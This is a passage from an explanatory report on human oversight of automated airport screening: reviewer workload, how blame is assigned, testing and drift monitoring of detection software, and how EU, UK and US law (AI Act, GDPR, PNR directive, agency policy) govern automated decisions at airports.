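It is doubtful whether any of these results apply to alarm-only viewing, because Buser's team measured workload in images per minute. An officer who sees only alarmed images may view two a minute instead of ten, but no longer gets the brief rests that easy images provided. The work could therefore be harder even with fewer images. An airport would be sensible to keep the 20-minute limit until it has measured how long officers can keep judging doubtful images well.

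Automation can also gradually weaken people's skills by giving them less practice. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed measurements of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that automation has made flying safer but has also given pilots fewer chances to handle difficult situations. Huang and colleagues raise a similar concern about new baggage officers, who may never learn to search an image properly if software has always shown them where to look. They did not measure this effect, but guarding against it would take little time. An officer who spent 20 minutes of each shift working without the software's marks, at six seconds an image, would search 200 complete images. If these included bags that the software had cleared, the session would also serve as a random check on the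 software.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

A serious objection to human review is that it can protect the system at the reviewer's expense. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

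In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because it reassures the public without correcting the faults.

In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system showed money missing from local branches, and 736 of the people who ran them were wrongfully prosecuted. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. Airports face the same temptation to blame individuals for a system's faults, though the consequences would usually be milder. After a missed weapon, it is simpler to discipline the officer who viewed the image than to ask why officers had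 four seconds per bag.

People should be blamed only for what they control. The people who approved the threshold should answer for the error rate, managers for staffing and time limits, and officers only for carelessness. An airport can test for carelessness by giving the same image, among many others, to ten colleagues under the same conditions. If seven of them also miss the weapon, the conditions or the image are to blame, and punishing one officer will not help the next. Matching blame to control is better than removing the reviewer, which would also spare the officer the blame but would leave a wrongly stopped passenger with nobody to talk to.

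Green proposes that before an agency relies on human oversight, it should have to show evidence that people can do the job it assigns them, and submit that evidence to public review. This would rule out some arrangements that airports might otherwise describe as safeguards. An officer who sees only a framed block of unknown material and has 15 seconds to dismiss it would probably fail such a test. A gate attendant who can take a new photograph and examine a second document would have a much better chance of passing. Secrecy about detection rates makes public review difficult for bag scanners, but an independent body with access to the results could do part of the review.

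### Testing a system before use

Even excellent reviewers cannot correct errors in cases they never see, so someone also has to supervise the system as a whole. That starts with a test before it goes into use. Suppose an airport wants to be confident that a scanner and its software miss fewer than 1 percent of a certain class of threats. It sends test objects through and the system detects every one. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of detecting n independent test threats in a row would be

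0.99^n.

If a screening system missed 1 percent of threats, its chance of detecting all of 299 test threats would be just under 5 percent. An airport whose system detects all 299 can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent. If the system misses one threat, the airport needs 473 tests to reach the same conclusion. Even a system that misses only 1 threat in 1,000 would fail the 299-test standard about one time in four. A system with a hit rate of 90 percent would miss about 30 of the 299 threats.

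Independence is the condition that testers can most easily break. Sending the same imitation bomb through the scanner 300 times mostly tests one bomb. If the airport has 30 different devices and packs each into ten bags, the ten results for a device are likely to be similar. In the worst case, the 300 tests amount to only 30, and detecting the device every time shows only that the miss rate is below about 10 percent. An overall miss rate can also hide a higher one for a particular type of object. If only 15 of the 300 objects are ceramic knives, detecting all 15 is compatible with missing up to 18 percent of ceramic knives.

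Tests with known threat objects cannot establish how well a screening system detects other kinds of threat, however many tests are run. A detection rate calculated from them assumes that future threats come from the same pool as the test threats. That assumption fails when attackers look for something the system has not been tested on. Before relying on a system, an airport should therefore also have specialists try to defeat it with new designs. If they fail, the airport can be more confident in the system but cannot calculate a detection rate for new threats, because nobody knows what share of all possible designs the specialists tried.

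### Watching for change

A system that passed its test can get worse as passengers carry new products, a scanner ages or someone changes a setting. Engineers call gradual loss of accuracy "drift". Holden and colleagues advise airports to record baseline performance during the first tests and compare later results with it, so staff can tell whether a change came from the software or the people using it.

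Everyday records give early hints. An airport can count how often the software alarms and how often officers overrule it, but these counts don't show why either happens.

| What changes | Possible causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The software alarms less often | It misses more threats, someone has raised the threshold, or passengers are packing differently | Run a fixed set of stored images through the software and look up recent changes to its settings |
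| The software alarms more often | A new harmless product, a scanner fault, or more real threats | Look at what the new alarms have in common |
| Officers dismiss more alarms | More of the alarms are false, or officers are tired or hurried | Give officers alarms to which the airport knows the answer |
| Officers hardly ever overrule the software | It is very accurate, or officers are merely confirming | Plant wrong verdicts |

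Stored images test the software but not the scanner that produces the images, so to test the scanner, testers have to send real objects through it. In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger carries a realistic test object to the checkpoint, and the result depends on the scanner, the software, the officer and the bag search together.

Suppose an airport runs 100 such tests a month, with objects that the checkpoint normally detects 90 percent of the time. It should expect about ten misses a month. If it investigates whenever there are 16 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every two years. If detection drops to 80 percent, the airport has an 87 percent chance of noticing within the first month. A small airport could not run so many tests alone, but several airports with the same equipment could pool their results.

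Threat image projection provides far more data about officers than covert tests do. Buser analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million projected threats and 1,194 covert tests. Officers who found more projected threats also did better in covert tests, so projection results reflect some real detection skill. The hit rate in covert tests was 79.5 percent, lower than for projections. Officers took only two or three covert tests each on average, far too few to judge an individual.

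Even with projected threats, it takes many images to measure an officer's skill reliably. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how far differences between officers' scores reflect skill instead of luck. In Buser's data, about 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. By the last half-year, officers had become better at finding the projected threats and their scores were closer together, so reaching 0.7 took 205 projections. Buser recommends at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory training. By the standard formula for longer tests, that requires about 1.7 times as many projections, or roughly 350 for the last half-year. The officers saw about 345 each in six months, so a decision based on a single month's score would have depended largely on luck. Replacing about a tenth of the stored images every year would help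 keep officers from memorizing them.

### Changes, records and the power to stop

Changing the software or its threshold can alter thousands of decisions a day, so it should be handled more formally than a routine update usually is. Someone at the airport or the screening authority should approve each change in writing, with the test results for the old and new versions. Officers should hear about the change before their next shift. Tesla sent drivers a safety update to their cars' steering software with a written summary that they could skip. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend requalifying users where a system's safety depends on how well they understand it.

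For every bag, whether cleared or alarmed, the log should record the software version and threshold, the output, whether an officer viewed the image and for how long, what the officer decided, and what any search found. Without records of cleared bags, investigators who learn that a knife reached an aircraft cannot tell whether an officer missed it in the image or no officer viewed the image. These records also protect officers from blame for bags that the software cleared alone.

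The airport needs a named person on every shift who can suspend the software, in one lane or everywhere, without asking the manufacturer or a commercial manager. This person should follow rules agreed in advance, and their performance review should not depend on the length of the queue. Someone else should decide when to restart the software, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone.

Airports can suspend the software only if officers can work without it. When Britain's e-gates failed in May 2024, there were too few people to take over. Airports could discover such a shortage before an emergency by rehearsing a few times a year. Suppose ten lanes normally handle 300 bags each an hour, and only two officers are free to view images. If each views for 40 minutes of the hour, at six seconds an image, they can check 800 bags, which is enough for two or three lanes. Without a plan for closing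 the other lanes, they would have less than two seconds for each image. The plan should therefore state which lanes close, who tells the airlines and how soon more officers can arrive.

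## What the law allows a machine to decide

The law requires only some of these safeguards, though an airport can adopt all of them voluntarily. For bag scanners, it requires very little human review. In Europe, separate laws on artificial intelligence, data protection, passenger data and aviation security each cover part of screening and use different legal tests. The United States relies mostly on instructions to its own agencies.

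### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices, sets requirements for systems it classes as "high-risk" and places few requirements on most other systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's wording after amendments in July 2026.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system safely.

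This resembles what the experiments suggest reviewers need. But Article 14 is about whether people can intervene, and doesn't require anyone to look at each output. A system could comply even if no one reviewed most of its decisions, as long as a trained supervisor could monitor its performance and switch it off.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance, without their active involvement. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because people who see a colleague's verdict first tend to agree with it. However, where the second check would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police and border authorities, who are the most likely users of these systems at an airport.

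None of these duties applies yet. The July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Act's existing bans still apply.

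Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private airport operator could therefore keep using an older system for many years without meeting Article 14.

### Which airport systems are high-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a manufacturer can't avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to be involved, even if that person makes the final decision, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. There is an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but it never applies to systems that profile people.

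The draft's examples suggest these classes for systems at an airport:

| System | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Border gate that compares a face with the passport's chip | Not high-risk | It only verifies a claimed identity |
| Corridor that recognises registered travellers as they walk through | Not high-risk | They signed up and take part knowingly |
| Cameras that search a crowd for wanted people | High-risk where not banned | The people take no active part |
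| Police software that detects weapons, suspicious parcels, gunshots or unusual movements | Not high-risk | It doesn't identify or profile anyone |
| Lie detector for border interviews | High-risk | Its output can sway a decision on entry |
| Risk score for someone entering the EU | High-risk | It profiles an individual |

The draft is less clear about a gate that also checks faces against a list of suspects. In one example, a border gate that also searches a criminal database counts as remote identification. In another, a scanner that checks faces against a terrorism watchlist at the entrance to a fenced event doesn't count, because people knowingly stand in front of it. Passengers at an airport gate also knowingly stand in front of the scanner. The final guidelines need to settle whether such gates count as remote identification, since that determines whether the two-person check applies.

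More surprisingly, the draft leaves weapon-detection software out of the high-risk policing uses because it looks for objects, even though a false gun alert can end with police pointing guns at a teenager, as it did in Baltimore County. Such software may still count as high-risk because the Act also lists systems used to dispatch emergency services, including police. Software that sends officers without an operator's check arguably fits that category, while software that only alerts a control room may not.

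Systems meant to detect intent face stricter rules. The AI Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring intentions from biometric data, and classes it as high-risk. Border lie detectors are high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision because, the European Commission notes, officers may rely on them too much. The Act bans using only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. A tool like iBorderCtrl would therefore probably be lawful under the Act, but would have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

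### Live face recognition in the terminal

Since February 2025 the Act has banned live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with few exceptions. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if the request is rejected. Nobody may use a match alone to make a decision that harms a person's legal position.

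Even under an exception, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. That limit would make it hard to justify permanently comparing every passenger with a general list of 1,000 wanted people.

The rules also depend on where in the airport the camera is. The draft guidelines treat an airport's common areas as public, but not passport control, so the ban doesn't apply there. They don't settle whether the departure lounge is public. The Act counts a place as public even if people must meet conditions to enter, so requiring a boarding pass probably doesn't make the lounge private.

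An airline that used live face recognition to find late passengers would not be working for the police, so the ban wouldn't apply. The system would still count as high-risk, and the airline couldn't waive the two-person check. Data protection law would also restrict how the airline used passengers' faces.

### Why bag scanners fall outside Article 14

An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale. The Act divides the relevant product laws into two groups, the second of which includes Regulation 300/2008, the EU's framework law on aviation security. Article 2(2) exempts systems covered by the second group from almost all of the Act, including Article 14. Only the classification rule and a few other provisions still apply.

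The most important provision left in force is Article 102. When the Commission writes detailed rules on approving and using security equipment that contains AI, it must take the high-risk requirements "into account". That duty has applied since 27 July 2026, so it did not cover the amendments made to the screening rules earlier that year. It is also weaker than a duty to comply, because the Commission has to consider human oversight but could conclude that thorough testing of the software is enough.

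It is debatable whether detection software is a safety component. Its purpose is to protect people, and the European Commission counts false negatives, such as missed bombs, among the failures that can make a component safety-relevant. But the software protects the aircraft and its passengers, not users of the scanner, and the EU's approval process for security equipment may not be the kind of assessment the Act means. For bags, Article 14 seems not to apply either way. If the software is high-risk by this route, Article 2(2) removes Article 14, and if it isn't, no other entry on the list seems to cover it.

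Aviation security law still applies, including its approval standards and its rules on who must view which images, and it regulates automated clearance directly and in more detail than the AI Act would. But the Act's separate treatment of aviation security covers only systems that are high-risk as part of a product. Remote face identification and traveller risk scores are high-risk because they are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the whole Act applies to them at airports too.

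### What counts as a significant effect

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such a decision is still lawful if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Decisions based on biometric identification need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

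The GDPR usually covers airports, airlines and immigration checks. When police process data to prevent or investigate crime, a separate directive applies. Its Article 11 forbids solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person nominally checks it. In a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, if officers nearly always follow a face-matching system's result, that result may be the decision, even though an officer formally confirms it. In their guidance, European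 data protection authorities also require reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

The GDPR doesn't define a "similarly significant" effect. Under the guidance, the relevant factors are how strongly a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes or discriminates against them.

A hand search of a bag will rarely qualify. It takes a few minutes, and everyone has to pass security screening anyway, so the alarm changes only how thorough the check is. A pat-down is a stronger case because it intrudes on the body. The case is stronger still for a passenger who gets one on nearly every trip because of a prosthesis or head covering. These short searches add up to a lasting burden that other passengers don't share.

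A missed flight is more likely to qualify, especially if it makes someone miss a job interview or a week's holiday. But an airport could argue that the software only ordered a check, and that the queue or the passenger's late arrival caused the missed flight. The argument is weaker if the airport knew that its checks regularly took 40 minutes. An airport cannot argue this when a system cancels someone's boarding pass.

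A shut gate is the hardest of the three to classify, because its effect on the passenger depends on how soon an attendant comes. If an attendant lets the passenger through after a minute, the attendant has made the decision that matters legally. The same gate could therefore comply with Article 22 during the day but breach it late at night, if no attendant is on duty and the passenger misses the last flight.

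### Passenger data and the 2022 ruling

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive is the law closest to an advice-only rule. Airlines send their booking files to a national passenger information unit, which checks them against databases and its own preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that staff must review every match individually by non-automated means. The directive also forbids authorities to rely on automated processing alone for any decision that harms someone legally or significantly affects them. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or for a national law that permits the decision.

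A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) bars a country from collecting this data for flights within the EU unless the country faces a genuine terrorist threat, either present or foreseeable. A traveller from Rome to Paris might therefore never go through this check.

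The Court also set conditions for the human review. Countries need clear rules with objective criteria, so that staff can check whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the criteria are discriminatory. Staff must document their reviews. Where appropriate, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the computer's. A traveller who goes to court must be able to understand how the criteria work, and the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. These conditions specify what a reviewer must do in each case in much more detail than Article 14 of the AI Act does.

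The ruling also limits machine learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the Court's ban on self-learning systems that can change the assessment process or its criteria "without human intervention or review". The commentary also reports that the Court thought opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, which would deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

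Lawyers can read this ban in two ways. On the narrow reading, a unit may use machine learning to find patterns in old cases if people then approve a fixed set of criteria. On the wider reading, even a fixed model is unlawful if nobody can explain its matches. The Court's words about changing criteria support the narrow reading, and its concern about remedies supports the wider one. A unit can satisfy both by using machine learning only to suggest rules that an analyst can read, test and defend.

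The directive doesn't cover bag scanners, identity gates or an airline's own fraud checks. But it does apply to simple rules that an analyst wrote by hand. Such rules may not count as AI under the newer AI Act, so the directive gives travellers more protection in these cases.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule on automated decisions after leaving the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to take significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so an officer's reflexive click should not count as meaningful involvement.

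The change gives airports little new freedom to automate gates that rely on face matching, because the stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including face templates used to identify people. These decisions need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. An airline may now have more freedom to automate a decision based on booking data.

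The police have their own version of the rule, which lets them postpone the usual safeguards where, for instance, telling a suspect would harm an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable, but this may be after the traveller has missed the flight.

### Agency policy in the United States

No general US law gives passengers a right to human review of automated decisions. Since 2001 a federal statute has required government employees to carry out passenger and baggage screening, except at airports with approved private screeners. The same statute requires explosives detection systems for checked bags, and in practice employees "carry out" that screening by operating the systems. Most checked bags travel without an officer having seen their image.

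The main policy on AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to government services. As in the EU, adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change this classification. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should get timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

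This definition includes safety, so unlike European data protection law, it could cover software that clears bags. But the rules bind federal agencies, not the local authorities that run most US airports and their cameras, and they exempt national security systems. They also give passengers no rights they can enforce in court.

The Department of Homeland Security added its own rules in a January 2025 directive, which forbids staff to use AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement actions such as arrests and searches, for civil enforcement or for denying government benefits. It is doubtful whether the ban covers a pat-down after a body scanner alarm. US courts treat checkpoint screening as an administrative search, which officers may carry out without suspecting anyone of a crime, so the department can argue that screening isn't law enforcement.

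An earlier directive on face recognition, from September 2023, required testing for unequal performance, let US citizens opt out where the purpose wasn't law enforcement, and forbade enforcement action based solely on a match. Press reports in early 2026 stated that the department had quietly removed these limits. A policy like this gives little protection because the agency it restrains can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

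Congress has considered firmer rules, including a 2023 bill that would have ended the TSA's use of face recognition. A later version, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025, would allow face recognition but require the agency to tell passengers they can decline, and would limit how long it keeps their images. The Senate Commerce Committee took the bill off its agenda in July 2025 after opposition from the travel industry. Both bills focus much more on whether the TSA may scan faces than on who makes the decision when a match fails.

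### Three cases

Suppose software clears a cabin bag with a knife in it, and no officer sees the image. EU law allows software to clear bags without an officer if the software is approved and the airport uses it together with an explosives detection system. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help either, because it protects the person whose data the system processes, and the bag's owner has suffered no harm. The other passengers are at risk, but the system made no decision about them. In the United States, the budget office's memorandum could require testing and monitoring, but not that an officer view every image. In both places, passengers depend on the regulators who approve the software and decide how airports may use it.

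In the second case, a border gate fails to match a woman's face with her passport. The EU's draft guidelines treat a gate that only makes this comparison as low-risk, however long it leaves her waiting. But EU border law requires an authorised authority to give precise reasons when it refuses someone entry, so the gate can only send her to an officer. No such rule applies at an airline's boarding gate, where Article 22 matters more. If staff check her passport within minutes, she has little to complain about. If nobody comes and she misses her flight, the airline would have to show that she had explicitly consented to an automated decision or that a law authorised it, and that she could have reached a person. In Britain the result would probably be much the same, because the gate uses biometric data. At a TSA gate she would normally get a manual check too, but under the agency's procedure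 rather than a right she could enforce in court.

The third traveller is flying into the EU, and a rule that compares booking data flags him. Staff at the passenger information unit must review the match before they pass it on, and the authorities can't detain or refuse him solely because of the match. An officer may still search his bag, since the directive is meant to identify people who need a closer look. If the system uses AI to score his risk, the AI Act's requirements will also apply, from December 2027 for a new system and by August 2030 for an older one that a public authority uses. If he were flying to the United States instead, an analyst might well review the match, but no statute would require it. He might never learn which rule he had matched, and the redress programme would help him only if the system had confused him with someone else.
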